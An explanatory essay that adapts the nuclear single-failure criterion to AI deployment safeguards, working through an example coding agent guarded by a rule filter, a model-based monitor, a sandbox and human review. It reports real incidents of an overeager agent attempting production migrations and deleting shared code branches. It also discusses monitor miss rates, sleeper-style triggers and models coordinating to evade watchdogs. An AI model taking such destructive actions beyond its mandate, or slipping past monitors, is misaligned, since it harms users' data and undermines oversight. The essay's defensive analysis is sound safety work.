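# Designing AI deployment safeguards to survive any single failure

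## What the single-failure criterion is and which AI safeguards it would cover

The single-failure criterion is a design rule from nuclear engineering that requires a safety function, such as cooling the reactor after an accident, to still work when any one thing has failed. Designers meet it mostly by providing spares, so that a plant never depends on one particular pump starting. Companies that deploy AI systems also use several safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful actions by the system. They tend to justify having several on the same grounds, that if one safeguard fails, another will catch the problem. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as one failure, a question nuclear regulators have had to consider since the 1960s.

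### Where the rule comes from

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed American reactors, formulated the single-failure criterion in the mid-1960s. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) traces its first use to the plant protection system, which detects trouble and starts countermeasures, and its next use to emergency core cooling. The AEC released a first draft of its general design criteria in November 1965. J. N. Sorensen reprints the 27 draft criteria in *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B to 10 CFR Part 50* (2002), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator. The fifteenth already requires enough instrument channels that "failure or removal from service of a single component or channel" does not block a necessary safety action.

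Staff papers in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* record industry's objections to details of a 1967 draft and the staff's responses. Some commenters thought two independent emergency cooling systems were unnecessary, and the staff agreed that one was sufficient if it had enough internal redundancy. Others said it was impractical to apply the single-failure criterion to the outside power supply, and the staff exempted it. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the resulting 55 criteria in 1971 as the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. According to Sorensen's NRC report, nine of them require a system to do its job "assuming a single failure".

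The 1971 definition still stands in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. A single failure is "an occurrence which results in the loss of capability of a component" to do its safety job. The next clause matters most for AI safeguards: "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." If one electrical fault stops two pumps, the designer has to treat the loss of both as one failure and show that the plant copes. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2015), written for the Canadian regulator, quotes a similar definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes any consequential failures along with the original one.

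The criteria set no numerical target for how reliable a safety system must be. They require spare equipment and equipment of different kinds, which regulators presumed would make the system reliable. Designers use probability only to decide which failures to consider. Nie and colleagues, for instance, consider only failures with a credible likelihood of happening.

### Redundancy, diversity and defence in depth

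Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks and the reactor starts losing water. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, such as two pumps that can each refill the reactor alone. Diversity means doing the job in different ways, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all. One sensor might start the pumps when pressure in the cooling circuit falls, and another when pressure in the surrounding building rises. Defence in depth means arranging protections in successive layers. Strong pipework makes a break unlikely, emergency cooling keeps the fuel from melting if a pipe does break, and the containment, a sealed structure around the reactor, holds in what escapes if the cooling falls short.

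Under the 1967 draft, the containment's designers had to assume that emergency cooling fails. Commenters found this inconsistent, since the containment itself depends on that cooling to survive, and the staff settled for a safety margin that reflects degraded cooling. Even in the field that invented the single-failure criterion, people negotiated how much each layer may rely on the one before it.

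Redundancy alone can satisfy the criterion, and this is its best-known weakness. *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2016) summarises older IAEA guidance under which identical spare components may pass. However, a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail for a shared reason such as fire, flood or human intervention, would nullify the redundancy. The AEC's 1971 notice lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters the agency had not yet settled, and the entry was still in the regulation in June 2026. In the meantime, the criteria require protection systems to use diversity "to the extent practical". They also require a plant to have two independent systems of different design principles for controlling the chain reaction, one of them using control rods.

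The clause about a single occurrence plainly covers a fire that burns through two cables. It is less clear whether the clause covers a design mistake built into two pumps, because nothing "occurs" to disable them. Nuclear regulators faced this problem again with software defects. Two AI safeguards built on the same underlying model could share this kind of flaw.

Electricity grids use a similar rule called N-1. In a network of N major elements (lines, transformers, generators), the remaining N − 1 must carry the load within safe limits after the sudden loss of any one. Operators simulate the losses one at a time to check whether the network would cope, and after a real loss they rearrange it so that it could survive the next. N-1 is therefore both a test of the design and a condition that operators must keep restoring while the grid runs. Nuclear plants deal with the same problem partly by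 limiting how long a part may stay out of service. Both rules apply where the grid connects to a nuclear plant. There, the Code of Federal Regulations requires two physically independent circuits from the grid but explicitly allows them to share a switchyard.

### Four safeguards around a coding agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that issues commands to software tools, maintain its code. The agent can edit files, run tests and, when a task requires it, change production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on. An engineer asks it to tidy up some old customer records, and the agent proposes a command that would delete a whole table from the live database.

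An AI agent can cause harm without being malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the safeguards around its coding agent, Claude Code, and draws on the company's internal incident log. In one incident, the agent attempted migrations (structural changes) against a production database. In another, it misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared repository. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

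In the example, four safeguards stand between the proposed deletion and the database: a rule filter, a model-based monitor, a sandbox and human review. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement of a layer of rules, one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer. The example adds a sandbox, such as the one Claude Code offers.

A **rule filter** checks the text of a proposed command against fixed, hand-written rules and returns a verdict, without using a learned model. The filter that Yang tested has 174 rules, each a text pattern, and returns allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person. Such a filter is predictable, but it covers only what its rules describe. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, it missed 13.4%. It missed 52.9% of the subset drawn from an outside collection, which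 covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials and network traffic. *AgentTrust* (2026) traces the weakness to actions whose harm depends on intent. On a collection made up mainly of such actions, rules gave the right verdict 48.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 85.2% for four model-based monitors.

Rules can also approve actions. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading, and runs them without further checks. Users can add their own "always allow" rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that these rules run before the model-based monitor, and that auto mode sets aside any rule so broad that it would let dangerous commands skip the monitor. A bad rule can therefore both miss a dangerous action and prevent the next safeguard from checking it.

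A **model-based monitor** is a language model that reads the proposed action and gives a verdict on it; many papers call it an LLM judge. Claude Code's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and removes tool output because it may contain hostile text. The monitor first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the same model reasons step by step, then confirms the block or allows the action.

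The second look makes the tool bearable to use, but it also lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, it raised the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through, from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. "Tidy up the old records" is the kind of instruction that can lead to this mistake. The monitor is also a Claude model, like the agent it watches, which may matter later.

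A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. When a program tries to open a file or contact another machine, the sandbox either carries out the request or returns an error, without evaluating whether the command is wise. Its advantage is that these limits apply whatever the agent intends, but the isolation takes effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. This is a particular problem for the company in the example, because its agent is supposed to reach production for some tasks. The sandbox can keep the agent away from the payroll server, but it cannot block access to the customer database without also stopping legitimate work on it, unless someone opens that route only for particular tasks.

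In human review, a person decides on an action before it takes effect or examines a record of it afterwards. To decide beforehand, the reviewer reads a prompt that shows the command, then approves or refuses it. Claude Code users approve 93% of such prompts. That figure is not a miss rate, since most of the commands are presumably harmless, but Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after a while. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

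The imagined company requires every change to production to pass all four safeguards. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, where the monitor normally replaces the human approver and a person steps in only after repeated refusals.

### Out of action, or working and wrong

The 25% and the 17% are different kinds of failure. A user who turns off the prompts disables human review for that session, so it can't stop even an obviously dangerous action. The monitor that let through 17% of the overeager actions was working normally but got those cases wrong.

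| Safeguard | Out of action | Working, but misses the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | The rule file fails to load, so commands pass unchecked | No rule matches the wording of this command |
| Model-based monitor | The model's provider has an outage and no verdict arrives | The monitor takes "tidy up" as permission to delete |
| Sandbox | A settings change switches the isolation off | The route to the database is open for another task, and the command uses it |
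| Human review | The engineer has turned the prompts off | The engineer approves the command without reading it properly |

The nuclear definition of failure, "loss of capability", concerns the first column. It describes a pump that will not start, which is the main way a pump fails. Language models also routinely miss things they should recognise while they are running. A company could show that the other safeguards stay in service when any one goes down, and still be relying on a monitor that misses a noticeable share of dangerous actions even when it is working normally. Safeguards that make judgements therefore need a separate measure for the second column, the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that get past every safeguard in the set.

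An outage need not be dangerous. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe state, or one shown to be acceptable, when it loses power. If a monitor stops responding, the equivalent would be to hold the deletion until it returns a verdict. Claude Code has a comparable rule for repeated refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if there is no one to ask.

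The two kinds of failure also interact. When a monitor answers "review", it refers the action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. Yang scores these answers in two ways, once as catches and once as misses. One monitor gave this answer on 47 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, and the choice of scoring reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right score depends on whether someone is available to review the action. If the engineer has gone home and no one is covering for him, human review has failed, and the monitor's catch rate falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

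What would the single-failure criterion require of this company before it gave the agent access to the live database? How should the company count two safeguards that tend to fail together? Reliability engineers express this tendency with a beta factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause, and AI researchers express it with an error correlation. How could anyone outside the company check the company's answers?

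## Stating the criterion for an AI deployment

Before the company gives its agent access to the live database, someone has to restate "survive any single failure" as a claim that a tester could disprove. That requires lists of hazards, safeguards and failures, as well as a number.

### Hazards, safeguards and failures

Let H be the list of hazards, the harmful actions that the safeguards exist to stop. The company's list might include deleting live data, sending customer records outside the company and taking a server offline. Nuclear designers work from a similar list of "postulated initiating events", such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the plant copes with them.

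Let S be the set of safeguards: the rule filter, the model-based monitor, the sandbox and human review. Let F be the list of single failures. For each failure f, the set D(f) contains every safeguard that f disables, directly or indirectly. If the monitor's provider has an outage, D(f) contains only the monitor. If one settings file controls both the sandbox and the approval prompts, an error in that file puts both in D(f). Working out D(f) is the hard part in practice, partly because a single failure may disable two safeguards built on the same model.

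The safeguards that remain are S ∖ D(f), the members of S outside D(f). Write m(h, S ∖ D(f)) for their joint miss rate on hazard h, and L(h) for the highest miss rate that is acceptable for that hazard. The criterion is then:

For every hazard h in H and every failure f in F, m(h, S ∖ D(f)) ≤ L(h).

The inequality has to hold for every pair, so the worst pair determines the result. Bašić and Vrbanić quote the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which tells designers to assume the worst single failure "at the most unfavourable time and configuration". For the company, the worst time is during a task that needs the customer database, when the route through the sandbox is open. The company therefore can't count the sandbox as protection against a deletion.

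A hazard can also disable safeguards. Nuclear analysts assume a single failure in addition to any failures that the initiating event causes. Suppose the company stores its audit log in the database that the agent can alter. A bad deletion might then erase the record that a reviewer would need, so the company can't count that later review as a safeguard either.

### Why there has to be a limit, and who sets it

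Learned safeguards, such as Anthropic's monitor, miss some harmful actions even when they are working. If the company set L(h) at zero, no deployment that relied on such a monitor could pass, but without a limit nearly every deployment would pass, because some safeguard nearly always remains after a single failure.

The company can derive the limit from the loss it would tolerate. Suppose it expects the agent to propose about ten dangerous deletions a year and accepts at most a 5% chance of losing a table in that time. If each deletion gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This is just under 5% when p is 0.5%, so the joint miss rate can be at most 0.5%. A limit per action is easier to use here than a limit per year, since a failure may last only an hour.

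This formula treats the ten attempts as independent, which is a simplification. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that developers who catch a failed attempt will tighten their controls, which lowers the risk from later attempts. They also note that an AI system may learn something about the controls from a failed attempt that goes unnoticed, which raises that risk.

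The criterion needs a measured joint miss rate. Multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates is not a substitute, because it assumes that they fail independently, which is in doubt. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion if their failures were independent.

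Who should choose the limit depends on who would be harmed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software must show that their products stay within maximum risk thresholds set by a regulator. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI risks, with stricter thresholds for worse outcomes. They draw on civil aviation, which uses a grid of five likelihoods and five severities to show which combinations are tolerable. They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment, which is a different quantity from a miss rate per action. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also uses a threshold, for how much a model with safeguards adds to the risk of large-scale harm.

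No regulator will set a numerical limit for one company's customer table, so the company has to set its own, preferably with its customers' agreement. It should do so before it sees any test results, because otherwise it can move the limit to fit them.

### Three refinements from nuclear practice

Nuclear rules count a part as having failed if it acts when it shouldn't. Bašić and Vrbanić quote the IAEA requirement that "Spurious action shall be considered to be one mode of failure". The emergency cooling system in NuScale Power's small reactor shows why. It opens large valves on the reactor vessel, and NuScale fitted each one with a small blocking valve to stop it from opening too early, while the pressure is still high. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves* (Doane, 2019), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners,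 gives the American version of the rule, under which "an unintended movement" of a part counts as a failure.

The equivalent for the coding agent is a monitor that blocks everything. Nothing harmful gets past it, but an engineer with an urgent repair will probably switch it off, or pass every refusal to a colleague who soon stops reading them. D(f) for this failure should therefore contain the monitor, and perhaps human review as well. Blocking can also do damage directly. Stopping a migration halfway may leave the table in neither its old form nor its new one, and the company should list this in H as a separate hazard.

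A second refinement concerns passive parts, such as pipes and tanks, which work without moving. The IAEA lets designers leave a passive part out of the analysis only if they can justify, with high confidence, that it is very unlikely to fail and that the initiating event won't affect it. That judgement can change, as it did in the United States for check valves, which let water flow only one way. According to Doane, the NRC's staff treated them as passive in 1977, but by 1994 operating experience suggested that they were less reliable than people had thought. The NRC began to treat check valves as active in new reactors that depend on weak natural forces to move their cooling water, unless the designer could document that the valves were as reliable as a passive part.

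NuScale argued that the closing of its blocking valve should count as passive too, and that a comparison with similar parts could show this without reliability data. The staff disagreed because the valve had no operating history and little testing, might have to work in hot water that was flashing into steam, and had to close fast and seal completely. The staff asked the commissioners to confirm that designers must assume the worst active failure unless they can show it isn't credible.

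Of the four AI safeguards, the sandbox is the closest to a passive part, so a company might assume that it can't fail. Under the NRC staff's reasoning, that assumption might be reasonable for a widely used isolation tool with years of records from similar deployments, but not for a configuration that the company's own engineers wrote last month, however simple it looks.

The remaining refinement covers failures that testing can't detect. Bašić and Vrbanić say a system must also withstand "identifiable but non-detectable failures", so the designer assumes that these have already happened when the single failure occurs. If U is the set of safeguards that such failures could have disabled, the company must meet its limit with S ∖ (U ∪ D(f)), which may be a much smaller set.

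Suppose the provider updates the model behind the monitor, and the new version approves almost every database command. Its verdicts still arrive on time and in the right format, and most are correct because most commands are harmless. Nobody will notice the failure unless someone regularly sends the monitor commands that it should block, so without such tests the monitor belongs in U. Once the company starts running them, it can remove the monitor from U, at least for this failure.

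Taken strictly, though, this refinement would rule out every learned monitor. Clymer and colleagues discuss models deliberately trained to misbehave when they see a particular trigger. An analyst can easily name that failure, but no routine test is sure to reveal it. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by considering only credible failures. An AI company will have to make similar judgements, and it should write them down, because deciding that a hidden flaw is not credible may determine whether the deployment passes.

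### The coding agent, one failure at a time

The table applies the criterion to one hazard, the deletion of a live table during a task that needs the database. The rule filter's miss rate of 13.4% comes from Yang and the monitor's 17% comes from Anthropic, although the two were measured on different sets of test actions. The table also uses two invented figures, a 4% chance that both the filter and the monitor miss a dangerous deletion and a 90% chance that the reviewer stops one that reaches him. "Yes" means that the safeguard can still stop the deletion.

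| Single failure | Rule filter | Monitor | Sandbox | Human review | Deletions that get through | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.4% | Yes |
| The rule file fails to load and commands pass unchecked | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1.7% | No |
| The monitor's provider has an outage and commands pass unchecked | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1.3% | No |
| A settings change switches the isolation off | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.4% | Yes |
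| The engineer turns the prompts off | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4% | No |
| An error in a shared settings file switches off both isolation and prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4% | No |
| The monitor blocks everything, so the engineer switches it off | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1.3% | No |

The number of safeguards alone is a poor guide to whether a deployment meets the criterion. The company has four safeguards and meets its limit when nothing is wrong, but it fails the criterion in five of the six failure rows. It passes the other only because the sandbox wasn't protecting the database.

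The company could add a fifth safeguard, but there are simpler repairs. It can make commands wait whenever the filter or the monitor returns no verdict, so that an outage delays work but lets nothing through. It can move the prompts' settings into a separate file and make the prompts impossible to turn off for production changes, so that an engineer who finds them annoying can't disable them there. It can also suspend the agent's access to production automatically whenever anyone switches the monitor off. With these changes every row passes, because they change what happens when a safeguard stops working, though the miss rates stay the same.

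These repairs depend on a person or software noticing the failure. If the updated monitor is approving everything and this goes unnoticed, 1.3% of dangerous deletions get through even before anything else fails. If the rule filter then also approves commands by mistake, only the reviewer is left, and 10% get through, which is twenty times the limit.

### Single failures or probability targets

Engineers have criticized the single-failure criterion since at least 1980. In *Deterministic Criteria Versus Probabilistic Analyses*, Weaver (1980) argued that strictly following it and the related rule on separating spare equipment can make a design less reliable than it could have been. Because both rules are meant to make systems reliable, he wanted regulators to include probability calculations in their licensing reviews. The same problem could arise with AI safeguards. A company might buy a second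 monitor to fill a gap in its table when spending the same money on training its reviewers would have stopped more harmful actions.

Under a probability target, the company would add up the risk from every state the system can be in, weighted by how often that state occurs, and compare the total with the limit. The criterion depends only on the worst single failure, however rarely it happens. A design can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the monitor in the table, before any repairs, is down for nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time, and nothing else ever fails. The average miss rate is then 0.401%, well within the limit, but the design fails the criterion because of those nine hours. Conversely, suppose a design has two safeguards that each miss only 0.4% of harmful actions when working alone, but are each down a fifth of the time, at random. The design passes the criterion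 because either safeguard can cover for the other. But both are down together 4% of the time, and every harmful action gets through then, so the design fails the probability target.

The NRC's advisers found both kinds of mismatch in reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005) says that searching for the worst single failure exposed design weaknesses and generally produced robust plants. But it also lists problems that spare equipment alone may not solve, including common-cause failures, several independent failures at once, failures of support systems and multiple human errors. The NRC had already added rules for some of these, including one for the loss of all mains power. When its staff modelled the removal of spare equipment from different systems, they found that it raised the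 frequency of core damage a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others, with the effect varying by two orders of magnitude.

One alternative the committee considered would have let plant owners choose a reliability target for each safety function and show that they met it. Frequent events would have called for more redundancy and diversity than rare ones. The committee thought it was too early to choose any alternative. It also raised the awkward question of how a regulator would define "noncompliance" with a reliability target.

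The strongest practical evidence against the single-failure criterion came from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. An analysis in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International found that the plant's engineered systems had held up remarkably well, even beyond the conditions they were designed for. But applying the criterion had not been enough, because the tsunami was "an overwhelming common cause failure mechanism".

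The criterion gives little protection against events its users haven't imagined. A defender could reply that the flood was one failure under the American definition, so the rule was sound and the analysts left out a large enough wave. But the rule would still depend on its users imagining the right events.

After the accident, European regulators kept the criterion and added to it. Bašić and Vrbanić write that WENRA now splits design accidents into those with a single starting event and those with multiple failures. Spare equipment helps a lot in the first group. For accidents with multiple failures, designers have to show diversity, for instance by adding an emergency power supply of a different kind from those that a common cause might disable together.

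The magazine's analysis warned that applying the criterion to every safety activity would be very expensive and could make plants so complex that they failed in new ways. But it did not recommend replacing the criterion with probabilities either. It repeated a criticism of probabilistic safety assessment, that a model of a complex plant has so many parts that "the analyst can obtain almost any desired answer", and preferred using such models to compare options.

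American nuclear regulation has since come to rely more on estimates of probability. The NRC's Part 53, an optional new licensing route for reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that applicants must evaluate risk systematically, whereas the older rules relied on standard assumptions such as the single failure. Part 53 still includes a fixed rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth*, that a safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises such limits as a legacy of older assumptions about reactor design.

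For AI safeguards, the fixed rule has two advantages over a probability target that it lacks in a mature industry. A probability target needs an estimate of how often each failure happens, and nobody has decades of records on how often a provider's update breaks a monitor. It also averages risk over time, which assumes that harmful actions arrive at the same rate whether or not a safeguard is down. That may be true of an overeager agent, but it isn't true of an attacker who learns of an outage, or of the kind of AI system that Clymer and colleagues worry about, which behaves well until it sees a good opportunity. Either could do harm even if a safeguard is down for only nine hours a year.

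It is sensible to treat the criterion as a minimum and also calculate the average risk where the data allow. The average would account for the two safeguards each being down a fifth of the time, which the criterion does not.

### Fault tolerance in AI safety cases

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes a similar requirement, adapted from a standard for industrial robots. Under this requirement, a single error or isolated failure of the AI component must not lead to "a loss of safety", and a system that can no longer operate safely must move to a fail-safe state. Developers have to turn this into criteria for their own application, in numbers if possible. The requirement covers failures of the AI component, while the criterion here also covers failures of the safeguards around it.

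Clymer and colleagues made the fullest early argument in March 2024, in a proposal for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They argued that no amount of testing can show that every AI system in a large population will always behave, because a rare input might never come up in tests but still occur in use. They compared this with a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing but will eventually snap in some car. Carmakers therefore fit independent brakes, and Clymer and colleagues proposed arranging AI systems so that several would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe. In their example, "watchdog" models monitor an agent, and three different models must all go wrong for a catastrophe to occur.

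The argument then has two parts. Developers first measure how often individual systems misbehave for unrelated reasons, and show that such lapses are unlikely to coincide. They then list the reasons systems might misbehave together, and argue that each is improbable. These include similar training data, an agent that finds a way past every monitor, user inputs that defeat several models at once, hidden triggers, and systems that wait for a chance to act together. The list omits the possibility that an ordinary input might affect all the models because they are internally similar, which was expected to be easy for developers to rule out through training.

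This is a probability argument, and it depends on the list of shared causes being complete. The single-failure criterion is less ambitious. For each shared cause on the list, it assumes the cause has occurred and requires the remaining safeguards to provide enough protection. If one flaw could disable both the agent's good behaviour and every watchdog, showing that the flaw is improbable would not satisfy the criterion.

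A later proposal, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), includes a "barrier argument", in which a developer shows that several independent safeguards exist. In its example, human review backs up automated content filters. To meet the criterion, the developer would also have to state how many harmful outputs the reviewers miss when the filters fail and all outputs reach them at once.

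### What developers' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks generally set capability thresholds and require safeguards once a model crosses one. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, developers then test how well the safeguards work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers usually rely on several layers of safeguards, and the Forum says that restrictions on a model's operating environment can limit harm "even if other safeguards fail".

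That resembles the single-failure criterion, but the test is different. According to the Forum, developers evaluate safeguards individually and in combination. A test of the monitor alone gives the 17%, and a test of everything together gives the 0.4% in the first row of the table. The other rows need a third kind of test, in which the company switches off everything in D(f) and measures what gets past the remaining safeguards.

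The criterion also needs a stated limit on risk, which is the weakest part of AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Without a stated tolerance, as the paper points out, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have little to check.

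European and Californian law both build on these frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A developer that included a numerical single-failure rule in its framework might therefore be legally bound by it in California, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

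## Finding everything that one failure disables

In the coding-agent example, one settings file controlled both the sandbox and the approval prompts. A real company may not know it has such a file until an error in the file switches both off. To fill in D(f), the set of safeguards that a failure f disables, the company has to look for these connections beforehand.

### Crossing safeguards with what they depend on

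The company starts by listing its safeguards and, for each one, everything that has to work and be correct for it to stop a harmful action. It puts these in a grid, with a row for each dependency and a column for each safeguard, and marks every row with more than one entry as a shared component.

The imagined company's grid might look like this:

| Dependency | Rule filter | Monitor | Sandbox | Human review |
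|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching program | Compares commands with the rules | | | |
| Base model | | Gives the verdict | | Writes the summary that the reviewer reads |
| Model vendor | | Runs the monitor | | Runs the summary tool |
| Administrator's credential | Can edit the rules | Can edit the instructions | Can change the isolation | |
| Network settings | | Carry requests to the vendor | Limit what the agent can reach | |
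| Action log | | Supplies the user's earlier messages | | Supplies the record for later review |
| Policy on deletions | Guides whoever writes the rules | Forms part of the instructions | | Guides the reviewer |
| Platform engineer | Maintains the rules | | Opens the route to the database | Approves commands |

Seven of the eight rows have more than one entry. The base model and its vendor need separate rows because they fail in different ways. A vendor can have an outage while its model is sound, and a flaw in the model will remain if the company switches to another vendor that offers the same model. The repairs in the previous section deal with an outage, but not with a vendor that serves a different version of the model without telling the company.

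A mistake in the policy can defeat every safeguard, but the policy is easy to leave out because a document doesn't break down. Suppose it mistakenly exempts the deletion of records more than seven years old from approval. The engineer writes that exception into the rules, the monitor receives it in its instructions, and the reviewer checks the policy and agrees. The table is deleted even though every safeguard works as its designers intended. Similarly, if the engineer misunderstands which database is live, his mistake can affect the rules he writes, the route he opens and the commands he approves.

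The grid contains only what somebody thought to list, and people tend to list what they maintain themselves. One way to find more is to follow a single command from the agent to the database and write down every file, account, machine and person involved. The search could go on indefinitely, since two vendors may rent computers from the same cloud company, which may buy its power from a single utility. It can reasonably stop at failures that are not credible, or that would stop the agent along with its safeguards.

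### Following a failure forwards

Engineers have a standard method for working through such a list, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set down as a procedure in 1949. The analyst takes one part at a time and lists the ways it can fail (its failure modes). For each mode, she records the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system and how someone would notice the failure.

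If the action log stops recording, the monitor loses the user's earlier messages and the later reviewer has nothing to read, but someone will probably notice that the file has stopped growing. If the log contains false entries, the monitor and the reviewer both use wrong information, and there may be no sign of trouble. The company should therefore count false entries among the undetectable failures from the previous section.

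An FMEA that covered only the four safeguards would miss this problem. It would list failures of the monitor and of human review in separate rows, without showing that a failure of the log they share could cause both. The analysis therefore also needs a row for every shared component.

Failures can also spread from one safeguard to the next. To find D(f), the analyst starts with the safeguards that depend directly on whatever failed. She then adds any safeguard that depends on one already in the set, and repeats until none are left to add.

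Suppose a vendor's update makes the monitor too strict, so it blocks hundreds of ordinary commands a day and refers them to the engineer. He starts approving them without reading them, then adds a broad "always allow" rule that runs before the monitor to reduce their number. The update has now weakened the monitor, human review and the rule filter, even though the filter uses no learned model. This sequence takes days or weeks, so the company has time to interrupt it, for instance by pausing the agent when the number of blocked commands exceeds a set limit.

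Human review can depend more directly on a monitor. A company with a busy agent can't ask a person to read every action, so it may show the reviewer only the actions the monitor escalates. If the monitor lets a deletion pass, the reviewer never sees it, however careful he is.

In the previous section's example, the reviewer saw every command, and 1.7% of dangerous deletions got through when the rule filter wasn't working. Now suppose he sees only the commands that the monitor escalates, and can release them. The monitor misses 17% of dangerous deletions and he wrongly releases a tenth of the other 83%, so 25.3% get through. If the monitor blocked commands by itself, only 17% would. The reviewer is still useful for correcting false alarms, but the company can't count on him to catch what the monitor misses.

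### Working backwards from the harm

FMEA traces a failure forward to its effects, while fault-tree analysis works backward from a harm to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Each combination is a cut set, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. Here, a set of failures counts as a cut set if it pushes the joint miss rate for a hazard above the limit L(h).

A minimal cut set with one member is a single failure that puts the company over its limit, so the company fails the criterion if any such set exists. It meets the criterion if it is within its limit when nothing has failed and every minimal cut set has at least two members.

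A simplified version of the example shows how to find these sets. Assume that each safeguard either stops the deletion or doesn't, and that the route through the sandbox is open. Let R, M and H stand for separate faults in the rule filter, the monitor and human review. Let B be a flaw in the base model that misleads both the monitor and the tool that writes the reviewer's summaries, and let P be the mistake in the policy, which affects all three safeguards. The deletion gets through if all three fail:

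(R or P) and (M or B or P) and (H or B or P)

Multiplying this out and dropping every combination that contains a smaller one leaves:

P, or (R and B), or (R and M and H)

The minimal cut sets are {P}, {R, B} and {R, M, H}. One wrong sentence in the policy (P) is therefore enough to defeat the safeguards, whereas three separate faults would have to coincide if the safeguards shared nothing.

The company might respond with a rule that the agent may never delete a live table, whatever the policy allows. The policy mistake then no longer affects the filter, and {P} becomes {R, P}. Every cut set now has at least two members, so the design passes the simplified test.

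The design still fails the actual criterion because only the filter protects the table when the policy is wrong, and the filter in the example misses 13.4% of dangerous commands, far above the limit of 0.5%. The yes-or-no version quickly identifies designs that can't meet the criterion, but a design that passes it must still be checked using measured miss rates. A stronger repair would be to give the agent a database account with no permission to delete tables. This doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command, though the company would have to add a row to its grid for whoever can change the permission.

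Checking for single failures is also much less work than finding every cut set. With 40 failures on its list, the company has 40 cases to examine, compared with 780 possible pairs.

### Claude's test environments

Several accidents in 2026 show what happens when nearly everything depends on one safeguard. They occurred during cybersecurity tests. To measure what the models could do, the developers had switched off the safeguards they use in public products.

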